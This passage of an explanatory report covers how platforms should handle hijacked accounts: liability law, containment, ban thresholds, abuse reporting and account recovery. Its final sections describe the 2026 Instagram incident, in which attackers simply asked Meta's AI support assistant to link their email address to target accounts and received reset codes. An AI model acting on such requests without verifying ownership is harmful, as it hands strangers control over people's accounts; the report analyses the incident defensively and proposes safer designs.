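The position also leaves open whether the platform or the owner must prove who used the account. If the platform must prove that the owner was at the keyboard, many cheaters will escape, because a login record rarely identifies a person. If the owner must prove that she wasn't, victims whose hijackers left few traces will fare no better than under Valve's rule. A reasonable compromise is to let the platform presume that the owner did it until there is specific evidence of a takeover, such as a new device that ended her sessions. The platform would then have to show why it still blames her. A permanent ban should also require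 stronger proof than a warning, because a mistaken ban does more damage.

Banning the owner doesn't give other players back the matches the hijacker ruined by cheating, though they may feel that someone should be punished. Once the hijacker has lost access, the ban doesn't protect them from him either.

### How the law divides stolen money

Banks have faced the same problem for decades, and lawmakers have not let them adopt Valve's answer. In the United States, a federal rule called Regulation E limits how much a customer can lose. According to the June 2026 text of eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer who reports a stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50. After that the limit is $500. If a bank statement shows a theft and the customer doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything the thief takes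 after that and before she tells the bank.

Carelessness does not change the customer's liability, even if they wrote the PIN on the card, according to CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, the American consumer finance regulator's official interpretation. The bank can't impose a stricter rule by contract, so a clause like Valve's, which makes security the user's responsibility whatever happens, would have no effect on these limits.

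A customer's delay in reporting a theft does count against her. In the regulator's worked example, she learns on Monday that a thief has her card but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she can lose $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she can lose only $150: $50 of the first sum and all of the second. She pays mainly for losses she could have prevented by reporting the theft sooner, and the bank has to show that an earlier report would have prevented them. Customers who were in hospital or on a long journey get more time to report.

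This is a better test of responsibility than password strength because a platform can see when an owner reported a takeover, though it may still have to estimate when she found out. Some companies go beyond the law. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* notes that card networks typically promise zero liability for unauthorised debit card payments, with some exceptions. They do so even though customers can lie about a payment as easily as players can lie about a hijacking.

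Under American law, customers also have no liability for fraudulent transfers by the bank's own employees, according to Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a copy of an older official commentary.

European law gives carelessness a larger role, but only after the bank has refunded the customer. In the case behind *Payment services* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), a Polish woman was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to an imitation of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. She told the bank the next day, but it refused to refund her because it considered her grossly negligent.

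On 15 October 2026 the Court ruled that a bank in this position must refund first, by the end of the next business day. It may refuse only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer herself of fraud and reports them to the national authority. It can then try to recover the money, but it must prove that she was grossly negligent or deliberately broke her duties. The ruling may change what banks do, because many in Belgium had been refusing immediate refunds while they investigated negligence, according to The Brussels Times' *EU court says banks must refund phishing victims before proving negligence* (2026).

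According to the law firm Freshfields, a proposed Payment Services Regulation would keep the bank's duty to refund but let it wait up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the customer of fraud. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the member states' governments approved the text on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. The European Parliament has scheduled its final vote for 14 December, and the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026).

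The regulation would also protect some customers who make a payment themselves because a fraudster posing as their bank tricked them. Before the bank could refuse a refund on the grounds of gross negligence, it would have to invite the customer to explain what happened, and it could not treat her silence alone as proof. Platforms that want to judge whether an account holder was careless could use the same procedure.

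The comparison has limits. Payment law decides who pays for a loss, and a bank can spread that cost across all its customers. A platform that wrongly lifts a ban lets a cheater back into the game, which harms the other players. Banks also know who their customers are, while a gamer may have given Steam little more than an email address. But both American and European law deal with false claims through investigations of suspicious customers, without making every victim pay.

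Cifas, the British fraud database, similarly files account takeovers separately from "misuse of facility" by account holders. A bank consulting the database can therefore distinguish a customer whose account was taken over from one who misused it. The ban notice on a Steam profile doesn't show whether the owner or a hijacker cheated, so other players will assume it was the owner.

### A cheating ban after a two-day takeover

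In a hypothetical case, a woman has played Counter-Strike 2 on the same account for eight years. At 22:00 on Friday, someone logs in from an unknown computer, ends the session on her PC and changes the recovery address. She notices on Saturday morning and reports the theft at once. That evening, someone cheats from the unknown computer, and Valve bans the account. Support staff return the account to her at 22:00 on Sunday, still banned, although she did not cheat.

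| How the intruder got in | Strict responsibility | Responsibility for carelessness | No sanction without authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password she had reused, with two-step login off | Ban stays | A lesser measure, such as compulsory two-step login | Ban lifted |
| A mistake by her phone company | Ban stays | Ban lifted | Ban lifted |
| An error by the platform | Ban stays | Ban lifted | Ban lifted |
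| Nobody knows | Ban stays | Depends on who must prove carelessness | Ban lifted |

Under Valve's current rule, the first answer applies in every row, but most of the reasons for that rule are weak here. The ban can't deter the owner from cheating she didn't do, and she reported the theft before she had a ban to escape. Valve has also done much of the checking already, since it had to establish who owned the account before returning it.

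If she had known about the takeover on Friday night and said nothing until Sunday, a rule modelled on Regulation E would make her partly responsible for Saturday's cheating. Even then, a short suspension for failing to report the takeover would be more fitting than a permanent ban for cheating.

The best remaining reason to doubt her is that she might have sold the account on Friday. Her prompt report doesn't rule that out, because a dishonest seller who wanted to keep both the money and the account would also report it quickly. Valve could look for an advertisement for the account, and check whether the intruder had to guess or reset the password or entered the right one on the first attempt. A correct first attempt wouldn't prove a sale, since a phishing victim also gives away the right password. Without a specific sign of a sale, the records support her story, and Valve should lift the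 ban and remove the notice from her profile.

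## Stopping the harm without punishing the owner

Valve may need days to determine who cheated on a stolen account, but it can stop the cheating at once by locking the account. Containing a hijacking usually takes several steps, because the hijacker may have more than one way into the account and may already have reached the owner's friends.

| Step | What it stops | Cost to an innocent owner | How the platform reverses it |
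|---|---|---|---|
| End all sessions, reset the password and disconnect outside applications | Anyone already inside the account | Logging in again and reconnecting applications | The owner passes a check and logs in |
| Freeze posting and payments | New scam messages, adverts and withdrawals | Silence, and lost income for a business | Lift the freeze and release the money |
| Hide recent content | Clicks on links already posted | Genuine posts from the same hours disappear too | Make the genuine posts visible again |
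| Undo changes to recovery details | A hijacker resetting the password | Confirming a new number or address again | Reinstate the new details |
| Warn contacts | Friends clicking or sending money | Embarrassment, perhaps lost customers | Send a correction |
| Preserve evidence | Loss of the login and session records | The platform holds more of her data for longer | Delete the copy when the case closes |
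| Notify the owner through a channel older than the takeover | The hijacker intercepting the notice | An unwelcome message | Nothing to reverse |

These steps can follow each other within seconds, but the platform should copy the login records before it changes anything. It should also undo any change to the recovery details before it sends a password reset code, or the code will go to the hijacker.

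How well ending sessions and resetting passwords works depends on how the hijacker posts. In the 2013 Twitter data, Thomas and colleagues found that 98% of the weight-loss adverts on hijacked accounts came through Twitter's own website and apps, which require a password or a live session, so these measures would have stopped most of them. But "gain followers" schemes sent 88% of their spam through outside applications, which can keep their access after a password change.

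Forwarding rules are another weak point in email accounts, because they can keep sending copies of the owner's mail to a hijacker after everyone has been logged out. In *Microsoft Account suspended after previous account compromise* (2026), a user called k describes a takeover in late 2025 in which the hijackers set up such rules. The user needed help from Microsoft's support staff to remove them.

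A warning to contacts is the hardest step to undo. The platform can limit the damage by warning only the people who received the suspicious messages and by wording the warning carefully. In the retired teacher's case, it could say that messages sent since two in the morning may not have come from her, which accuses nobody and is accurate even if the alarm is false.

The notice to the owner should go to an email address or phone number that was on the account well before the hijacking, and preferably to more than one, because in a SIM swap the hijacker also controls the old phone number. According to Steam Support's *Restricted Steam Account*, Valve usually doesn't email the owners of restricted accounts and instead shows a message on the account itself, so an owner who isn't playing that week may not see it. Emails are also risky, because scammers pose as Valve staff and claim that an account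 is under investigation. A safe notice would ask for no codes and tell the owner to open the platform's site herself.

Owners may also need evidence for the police. In *Account Takeover*, a guide for crime victims in Maryland, Prince George's County asks victims when they first noticed the activity and requests screenshots. An owner who is locked out can't take screenshots of posts the platform has hidden, so the platform should give her a record of them once it has confirmed her identity.

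Not every alarm justifies all seven steps. In the earlier example of a behavioural detector, only one alarm in 400 was correct, so freezing every flagged account would silence hundreds of innocent people for each hijacker. An unusual login alone might justify an extra security question, while a recognised scam link justifies a freeze even if the owner posted it.

### Why the first day matters

Thomas and colleagues estimated that stopping a hijacking campaign within 24 hours would spare 70% of victims. They treated each campaign's first tweet as its start and measured how long afterward each victim first posted the spam. Only 30% did so within a day, and the researchers assumed that a complete stop would have saved the rest.

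The figure is high because these campaigns spread slowly. A victim's friend has to see the message, follow the link and give away a password or install something before the friend's account can pass the scam on. By comparison, 65% of the fraudulent accounts in a spam campaign posted within its first day, since their operators didn't have to wait for anyone to be fooled. The median hijacking campaign lasted nine days, compared with one day for campaigns run from fraudulent accounts.

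A user's risk rises with the number of contacts whose accounts have been hijacked. Stopping the first hijacked accounts early therefore blocks the messages they would have sent and keeps other users from seeing many of their friends seem to recommend the same link.

The 70% is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that Twitter would recognise every campaign within a day and stop it completely. If Twitter caught only half of them in time, and those were of typical size, the figure would fall to 35%. The estimate also assumes that the scam spread from earlier victims to later ones. If the criminals were instead working through a list of stolen passwords, locking the first accounts wouldn't protect the rest.

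Recognising a campaign within a day looks feasible. Spam tweets that were deleted from hijacked accounts had been up for a median of less than an hour. The researchers couldn't tell whether the owner or Twitter had deleted them, and the figure leaves out spam that stayed up. Still, they proposed using these deletions as an early warning, because many people deleting nearly identical tweets at the same time suggests that none of them meant to post the tweets.

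For a single account, the useful period is much shorter. If the hijacker sends the teacher's 340 contacts one message each over ten minutes, a freeze after two minutes spares 272 of them. By the next morning, all the messages have been sent, though hiding them may still help anyone who hasn't read them.

### When a ban is worth the risk

Speed is a good reason to freeze an account, but a permanent ban needs a further justification. Let *p* be the probability that the owner is guilty, *B* the cost of banning an innocent owner, and *R* the cost of leaving a guilty one free. The expected costs are:

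- if the platform bans the account: (1 − *p*) × *B*
- if it leaves the account alone: *p* × *R*

Banning is the cheaper choice when *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *R*).

If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as a missed offender, then *B* = 9, *R* = 1, and the platform should ban only when it is more than 90% sure of guilt.

The earlier example of 1,000 accounts flagged for scam links, 100 of them hijacked, shows what the rule does in practice.

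| Accounts | Hijacked | Owner responsible | Cost of banning all | Cost of banning none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 100 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| New device | 80 | 72 | 720 | 72 |
| No new device | 20 | 828 | 180 | 828 |

If a platform ignores the device record, it is exactly at the threshold where a ban does as much harm as doing nothing. If it bans only the accounts with no new device, the total harm falls from 900 to 252. This rule minimises the total harm, but it still bans 20 innocent owners, so they need a way to appeal.

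Choosing *B* and *R* is a moral judgement that depends on how serious the violation is. Suppose the hijacker or the owner is draining people's savings, and *R* is 81. The threshold falls to 9/90, or 10%. Under the rule, it is now better to ban all 152 accounts with a new device, even though more than half belong to victims, because the total harm is 720 if they are banned and 5,832 if they are left alone.

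A freeze is better than either. Suppose that freezing an account while the platform investigates does 0.5 units of harm to an innocent owner and limits the harm from a guilty one to 1. The total harm for the same 152 accounts is then 80 × 0.5 + 72 × 1, or 112. Severe harm is therefore a strong reason to freeze an account quickly, but a much weaker reason to ban it permanently before anyone checks the login records.

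The platform still has to make a decision after investigating, and mistakes in that decision add to the 112. Once the freeze lifts, a guilty owner can again do the full 81 of harm, so the platform should return the account only if the probability of guilt is below 10%. More serious violations require stronger evidence of a takeover before the owner gets the account back.

A freeze also does more harm the longer it lasts. If the 0.5 is the harm from one day, a freeze of 18 days harms an innocent owner as much as a ban. The Australian restaurant had this problem when its payouts stayed frozen after its owner had secured the account. A freeze should have a deadline by which the platform either lifts it or gives a reason for extending it.

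Critics can reply that a freeze deters less than a ban. A scammer who expects an immediate ban has more to lose than one who expects a review and can prepare for it by making the account look hijacked. Others can also abuse freezes, for instance by filing false reports to silence a rival on the day of a product launch.

The loss of deterrence depends mostly on how often the review clears guilty owners, because owners it finds guilty are still banned. If it wrongly cleared 5% of the 900 guilty owners in the example, 45 would escape the ban. With *R* at 1, the harm from that is 45, whereas the harm from banning the 100 hijacked owners is 900. The two harms would be equal only if *R* were 20. This comparison leaves out any new scammers the softer rule attracts, and nobody can know that number in advance. A platform could estimate it by tracking how many of the accounts it clears break the same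 rule again.

False reports are easier to deal with. A platform can require its own evidence before it freezes anything, such as a known scam link or a new device that has ended the owner's sessions. Steam Support says it disregards false reports but doesn't explain how it recognises them.

### What the enforcement system has to record

Many enforcement records have room for only one finding, that the account broke a rule. A fairer system would record separately which rule the content broke and who was responsible. The entry for responsibility needs its own reason codes, such as "owner", "suspected hijacking", "confirmed hijacking" and "unknown". The platform can then train its scam filter on the posts from the teacher's account, but leave her account out of the training data for a model that detects dishonest owners.

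Strikes from the takeover window should be suspended, not cancelled, while a claim is open. A suspended strike doesn't count towards a heavier penalty, but the platform can reinstate it if the claim fails. The case of the baker whose account was hijacked from Tuesday to Wednesday shows how this would work:

| Violation | While the claim is open | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday: fake review from her phone | Strike counts | Strike counts |
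| Tuesday, 02:00: scam links from an unknown laptop | Strike suspended | Cancelled, confirmed hijacking |
| Tuesday, 08:00: fake review from her phone | Strike suspended | Reinstated if the evidence shows that she wrote it |
| Tuesday, 20:00: scam links through the hijacker's application | Strike suspended | Cancelled, confirmed hijacking |
| Friday: scam link from her phone | Strike counts | Strike counts, unless there are signs of a new takeover |

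A reinstated strike should keep its original date. Otherwise an owner whose claim takes three months to resolve would carry the strike for three months longer than someone who never made a claim.

A hijacker who gets into a personal profile may go on to the advertising account connected to it, as happened to many of the Israeli victims. The platform should therefore check linked accounts and freeze their payments if necessary. But it shouldn't ban them automatically, because that would also punish bystanders such as the Australian marketer's clients.

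The platform should also delete nothing while a claim is open, or for some time after a takeover even if nobody has made a claim. The Microsoft user reports recovering the account, but by May 2026, about half a year after the hijacking, Microsoft had suspended it for "Abuse of our Platform and Services" and rejected an appeal. The user believed that the abuse dated from the takeover and pointed out that Microsoft should still have the support records. The story is unverified, and the user was only guessing about the dates. But if a platform can punish an owner for something that happened six months ago, it needs to keep login records for at least that long, and whoever reviews the ban needs to see the record of the recovery.

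### How platforms lock and suspend accounts

Steam has some of the clearest published rules for holding an account without blaming its owner. According to Steam Support, some account locks freeze an account until the owner contacts support, while others are penalties for breaking Steam's rules. Each lock comes with a message explaining what it restricts and why. In rare cases where a lock might not be enough, Valve can suspend the account "to prevent the account's use until it can be restored to its owner".

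That is containment in almost exactly the sense used here. But Valve uses the same two words for penalties, since it also suspends accounts for illegal activity, and a lock can be permanent. A friend who sees that an account is suspended can't tell whether its owner is a victim or a criminal, and a model trained on suspensions couldn't distinguish them either unless Valve records the reason separately.

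Steam's other rules can leave an owner with penalties for what a hijacker did, even if the owner was well protected during the takeover. Valve can restrict all the accounts a person owns for a violation on any one of them. It bans accounts involved in scams from trading, usually permanently, and the published rule makes no exception for scams by a hijacker. It also keeps anti-cheat bans in place after returning a stolen account.

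Wikipedia separates protection from punishment more clearly, since its blocks on compromised accounts have no purpose once the rightful owner is back in sole control. X, like Valve, uses "suspended" for both accounts under investigation and accounts being penalized. Meta's published policy gives the company more discretion. It may ask who owns a compromised account, but it may also remove the account for serious violations, whoever committed them.

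Microsoft's position is harder to establish. An AI-generated answer to the user k on Microsoft's forum said that enforcement applies to the account even if an attacker caused the activity. Microsoft warns that such answers may be wrong, so this isn't good evidence of its policy. As the user describes it, the suspension cut off more than ten years of Xbox games, subscriptions, other purchases and stored files, which shows how much can depend on one account.

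### When a hijacker posts child abuse material

When a hijacker posts sexual images of children, platforms have the strongest reasons to act quickly, and a mistaken accusation does the most damage. Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over such material after hackers had seized them. American federal reporting law doesn't require a permanent ban in these cases, though some platforms may assume that the law does.

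The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* applies when a provider gains actual knowledge of an apparent violation of the laws on child abuse material. The provider must then report the facts "as soon as reasonably possible" to the CyberTipline, the reporting system of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Providers with at least 100 million monthly users face a fine of up to $850,000 for a first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. The statute doesn't require providers to search for the material. A suspected hijacking doesn't exempt a provider from reporting, because the duty depends on the apparent crime and not on who committed it.

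After filing the report, the platform must also preserve the report's contents for one year, up from 90 days before 2024. It must also keep other reasonably accessible data that may give context about the material or the person, which on a natural reading includes the login and session records that could show a takeover. It must store all of this securely and limit which employees can see it. The platform should therefore remove the images from the account immediately, keep them only in this restricted storage, and never put them back when it restores the owner's other posts.

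The provider has more freedom over what the report contains. It has "sole discretion" over whether to include details of the person involved, the time and method of the upload, and the IP address. The statute describes that person as someone "who appears to have violated" the law, who may not be the account's owner. The section on reporting doesn't mention closing the account. A provider can meet its legal duties by reporting promptly, preserving the evidence and freezing the account, and then investigate who uploaded the images.

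The CyberTipline reporting form already lets platforms report that an account was hijacked. Boostport's *cybertipline* (2026) is a software package for filing these reports, with data fields generated from the CyberTipline's technical specification. The section on the reported user has a yes-or-no field described as "This account has been compromised, hacked, or hijacked." Other fields record whether the platform disabled the account temporarily or permanently, when it re-enabled the account, and whether it notified the user.

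A yes-or-no field can't convey a suspicion, but the form also accepts notes, device identifiers and a list of IP addresses, each labelled as a login, an upload or some other event. In a case like that of Jason Keilman, the hearing-aid fitter whom Meta banned for life, a report could list the suspicious logins alongside the address used to upload the images, and add that the owner had reported an unauthorised charge. It should leave investigators to decide whether the account was hijacked, because an abuser could stage a takeover.

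This information should reach the police. Since an amendment in December 2025, recorded in the U.S. Code, NCMEC has had to pass on each report together with "all supplemental data included in the report". The information would also serve NCMEC's aims, since NCMEC's *Briefly* says that some reports lack the information needed for further action and calls for incentives to include more detail about users. Details that identify only the owner of a hijacked account would send investigators to the wrong person.

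Moderation software can make that mistake more likely. According to ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline*, the open-source moderation tool Coop organises these reports around a user rather than individual pieces of content. That makes sense when an offender has uploaded many files, but it means a reviewer starts with the account holder's name, so the same screen should also show recent logins and any open hijacking claim.

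If the platform discovers the takeover before it finishes the report, it can add evidence of the takeover. The software also lets the platform retract an unfinished report, but that would be the wrong response to a hijacking because somebody still uploaded the images. If the platform learns of the takeover later, it could file a second report and enter the first report's number in the field provided.

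An owner may have little recourse in court if the platform does none of this. The U.S. Code's *Limited liability for the reporting, storage, and handling of certain visual depictions* restricts lawsuits against providers over their reporting, with some exceptions. This protection encourages platforms to report, but it also weakens their incentive to check whose conduct they are reporting.

Congress may soon change these rules. The U.S. Congress' *STOP CSAM Act of 2025* (2025), as reported by a Senate committee that June, would require each report to include its subjects' names, addresses and account details, where reasonably available. It would give providers at most 60 days to report and require them to make their best efforts to follow the CyberTipline's structure, which could encourage them to use the hijacking field.

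In *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, Mollenkamp (2026) reports that senators have put the legislation into an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to *The STOP CSAM Act in US defence bill negotiations and end-to-end encryption* (2026), the amendment would let victims sue companies that recklessly host child sexual abuse material, with a defence for those that remove it within a set time after learning of it. Congress had not published the final text by 5 December 2026. The threat of lawsuits could make platforms quicker to ban accounts, although the defence requires them only to remove the material, not to ban the owner.

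The 2025 version would also impose a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000 on a provider that knowingly files a report with materially false information. A provider that knew about a takeover and still named the owner as the uploader could face that penalty.

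## Returning the account to its owner and not to a thief

After freezing a hijacked account, the platform has to decide who should get it back, which is separate from deciding whether to lift any ban. The retired teacher writes that a stranger has changed the password, email address and phone number on her account, but the hijacker can send the same message. If he has also turned on two-step login with his own phone, only he can enter the codes the platform sends.

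A recovery procedure that asks for less proof helps owners who have little, but it also helps thieves. Suppose that 1,000 people ask for access to accounts, and 50 of them are thieves:

| Procedure | Owners who pass | Thieves who pass | Accounts returned | Accounts given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 20% | 760 | 10 |
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 475 | 1 |

The easy procedure looks better only if few thieves apply. In that case, it returns 285 more accounts than the strict one and gives away only nine more. But thieves look for the easiest way in. If word spread and 5,000 of them applied, the easy procedure would give away 1,000 accounts, more than it returned, while the strict one would give away 100. Many of the victims would never have asked for help, because a thief can also use recovery to take an account that hasn't been hijacked.

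### Which proofs a thief can copy

Proof of ownership is useful only if a hijacker would find it hard to produce.

| Proof | How a thief could pass | Why an owner might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Current email address or phone number | He has replaced them with his own | She doesn't control the new ones |
| Contact details from before the takeover | He is in her email account or has done a SIM swap | She has given up the old number or address |
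| A known device | He stole it, lives with her or put malware on it | She has lost or replaced it |
| An identity document | He has a forgery or a stolen copy | The account isn't in her legal name |
| A face scan | He has made a fake video from her photographs | The account has no pictures of her |
| Vouching by contacts | He writes to her friends from her own account | Her friends don't answer in time |
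| A secret committed in advance | She kept it where he could find it | She has lost it or never set one up |

To use old contact details, the platform has to keep a dated history of them. The takeover of the baker's account began at 01:40 on Tuesday, so the platform should send the code to an address that was on the account on Monday evening. Very old details are risky because phone companies reassign disused numbers. A number the baker gave up five years ago may now belong to a stranger.

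An identity document proves someone's name, which helps only if the platform knows the owner's name. Miles, the business owner in New York State, failed this check because someone had changed the name on her account. The platform should have compared her document with the earlier name. If a gamer signed up with a nickname and an email address, the platform has no real name to compare with the document.

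Identity checks also reduce owners' privacy. A person who gave the platform only an email address must now send it a passport, just after learning that a stranger could get into her account. Someone who uses a false name to hide from a violent former partner may prefer to lose the account. If the platform keeps copies of the documents, thieves have a reason to steal them, since they can be used to pass the same check elsewhere. An owner can't change her face or date of birth as she could a leaked password. A platform can reduce the risk by deleting the document once it has recorded the result, and by offering another kind of proof to people who don't want to send one.

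Meta has added a selfie video to its recovery methods, which it calls optional, but the video may be the only option left for an owner who has lost her phone and her email account. Comparing the video with the teacher's posts wouldn't help her much, because they are mostly of her garden. Someone who posts many pictures of herself gives a thief material for a deepfake, a realistic fake video made with AI.

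Friends can vouch for an owner without any documents. Suppose she names five friends in advance and needs three of them to confirm a recovery request. If she has an 80% chance of reaching each friend, and a thief has a 30% chance of fooling each, she succeeds 94% of the time and he succeeds 16% of the time. Requiring four friends cuts his chance to 3% but also lowers hers to 74%. These figures assume the friends decide independently. One convincing message from the hijacked account might fool all five, so the platform should tell them to phone her before confirming.

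### Wikipedia's committed identity

Many Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, so a passport would prove little about who owns their accounts. Wikipedia offers them a method called committed identity, which relies on a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but nobody has a practical way to work back from the string to a text that is hard to guess. The method works like this:

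1. The owner writes a long secret text and stores it somewhere outside the account.
2. She runs it through a hash function such as SHA-512, which produces a string of 128 characters.
3. She publishes the string on her Wikipedia user page and names the function she used.
4. If someone takes over the account, she sends the secret text privately to the people handling the case.
5. They run it through the same function and compare the result with the published string. A match shows that she knows the secret behind it.
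6. She chooses a new secret and publishes its hash, because other people have now seen the old one.

A hijacker can replace the string on the page with one of his own. But Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page with its date, so the people checking the claim can use the string from before the takeover.

The secret has to be hard to guess, because anyone can copy the published string and test guesses against it. If the secret were a ten-digit phone number, a computer making ten billion guesses a second would try every possibility in one second. Six words picked at random from a list of 7,776 allow about 2.2 × 10²³ combinations, which the same computer would need roughly 700,000 years to try. The owner also has to keep the exact text, since even one extra space produces a different string.

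Committed identity reveals nothing about the owner unless she puts personal details in the secret. She has to set it up before the account is hijacked, which most people won't do. It also can't detect an account sale, because a dishonest seller could keep the secret and use it to reclaim the account.

The backup codes that many services offer with two-step login are a more familiar version of the same idea. However, a hijacker inside the account can often generate new codes and cancel the old ones, a weakness that Wikipedia's page history avoids. A platform could fix this by continuing to accept the old codes, for recovery only, for some weeks after anyone replaces them.

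### How often owners get back in

The best published success rates are more than a decade old. In their 2014 study of hijacked Google accounts, Bursztein and colleagues reported these results:

| Recovery method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code by text message | 81% |
| Message to a secondary email address | 75% |
| Fallback methods, such as security questions | 14% |

An owner with a working phone number on file had about a four in five chance of recovering the account, while one who had to rely on a fallback method had about a one in seven (14%) chance. Some of the other 86% may have been thieves, so Google was not necessarily wrong to refuse them. The figures suggest that keeping a second contact address up to date is the most useful thing an owner can do.

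Ten years later, some Facebook and Instagram users said they had no working way to recover their accounts. *Class Action Complaint* (2024), a lawsuit against Meta, alleges that the company "does nothing" for hacked users because it cut its support staff in the layoffs of late 2022 and early 2023. The lawsuit also cites a letter in which state attorneys general told Meta that complaints about account takeovers had risen by 270% to 740% in a year. These are one side's allegations, and complaints can rise faster than takeovers.

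Meta has since reported an improvement, but without the numbers needed to judge it. In December 2025 Meta said that the "relative success rate" of recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. A 30% relative rise could take the rate from 14% to 18%, or from 60% to 78%. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) describes the claim as a 30% rise in the number of users who recovered their accounts, which is a different measure. If the 30% worldwide fall in new hacks also held in North America, a 30% higher success rate would mean 9% fewer recoveries (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91). The rate is probably the correct measure, since Meta's own announcement uses it.

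### The 2026 Instagram incident

Meta credited AI with part of this improvement and went on to automate more of its support. On 19 March 2026, it widely launched an AI support assistant that it said could reset passwords and typically responded in under five seconds. It also began to offer the assistant to people who couldn't log in, starting with some cases in the United States and Canada. These users are the riskiest to help because they have given no proof that the account is theirs, while logged-in users have usually entered a password.

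The abuse that began on 17 April became widely known only on 31 May, when instructions spread through groups on the messaging app Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the target's home town, asked for a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. He then asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the code let him choose a new password.

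The hijackers used the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, to post political messages. They also took the accounts of the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior US Space Force official. Other hijackers wanted short usernames, which they claimed could sell for more than half a million dollars in total.

Early reports said hackers had talked a chatbot into breaking the rules. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram* quotes one request, which begins "Just link my new email address" and then gives the target's username and the attacker's address. The attacker told no elaborate story and didn't pretend to work for Meta.

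Meta blames ordinary software in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. Users could ask the tool to send a reset link to their email address. Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended", but that because of a bug in "a separate code path", the system did not properly check that the address belonged to the account. The system therefore sent the link to whatever address the person had typed.

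The two explanations call for different repairs. If the attackers had manipulated the model into ignoring a rule, Meta would need a model that is harder to manipulate, or one with less power. If a check in the surrounding software had failed, a stricter model might have refused some requests, but the fault would have remained. The attacker's plain request worked without any persuasion, which fits Meta's explanation. A human support worker who entered the same address into the same faulty system would presumably have sent the link as well. But Meta has not published the code, and it has an interest in protecting the reputation of its AI products.

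Meta and the hackers behind the video agree that two-step login stopped the attack. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-step login. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) adds that attackers apparently got past extra identity checks with deepfakes made from the targets' Instagram pictures. Nobody has confirmed this, and Meta's letter doesn't mention it. If it is true, face scans are weakest for the prominent people hijackers most want to attack.

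It is also unclear how long the flaw existed. Telegram messages seen by 404 Media suggested it had existed for several months, according to *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People’s Instagram* (Tangermann, 2026), but Meta's dates indicate just over six weeks.

### How many accounts the hijackers took

The figures 20,225 and 34,000 come from different counts. Isaac and Tan took their figure from internal Meta documents in June 2026, and Meta gave its own to the regulator in Maine. The letter to Nebraska, which reports 37 users there, explains whom Meta counted.

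| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 34,000 | Accounts affected in some way |
| 20,225 | People whose password someone reset through the tool, who had no two-step login, and whose account an outsider probably entered |
| More than 3,500 | Accounts whose username the hijackers changed |

The 20,000 breached accounts in Isaac and Tan's report match the filing, but neither source explains the other 14,000 or so. For many of these, an attacker probably obtained a reset link but couldn't log in, because the account had two-step login or Meta cancelled the link in time.

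this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI* reports the filing as "at least 20,225" people. Meta's letter calls its count an upper bound, since some of the people who reset a password through the tool may have been the real owners. That uncertainty is itself a consequence of the faulty check. Once the tool had accepted an unfamiliar address, Meta couldn't always tell an owner with a new email account from a thief.

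The hijackers could see the owner's date of birth, contact details, private messages and activity history. Platforms use some of these facts as security questions, so they should stop treating them as proof of ownership for these accounts. The hijackers also changed usernames, so an owner who searches for her account under its old name may find nothing, or find somebody else's account.

### What Meta changed

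Meta says that on 31 May, the day it discovered the abuse, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the tool. It put every account that might be affected behind a compulsory security check and told the owners to reset their passwords. According to the filing with the Office of the Maine Attorney General, Meta notified consumers on 19 June, 19 days after the discovery, although some users received password reset notices in the first week of June.

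On Monday 1 June a Meta spokesman said the company had fixed the problem. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram groups claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. Neither proves that the fix had failed, because some owners may have noticed only on Tuesday that a hijacker had taken their account on Sunday, and people selling stolen accounts have a reason to exaggerate.

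Meta told Nebraska that before relaunching the tool it would make the system check an email address against the account before starting any reset. It also promised to review similar recovery tools on its other platforms. But Meta switched off less than the phrase "disabled the AI-assisted support tool" suggests. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, it had decided to "leave all products on" and pause a single experiment called IG Forgot Password Chat.

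Meta doesn't appear to have said whether it has resumed that experiment. Its undated product page, *Customer support*, still advertises secure password resets and help for some people who can't log in, so the wider assistant seems to remain available. But the page doesn't make clear whether locked-out Instagram users can again reset a password through the chat.

### Designing a safer way back

The Instagram tool would have been safer if nobody in the chat could choose where the reset link went. The assistant could pass only a username to a separate program, which would look up an established address and send the link there. The assistant would never handle the address, so neither a persuasive attacker nor a mistake by the assistant could change it. An owner who had lost access to that address would need to request a replacement separately and pass stricter checks.

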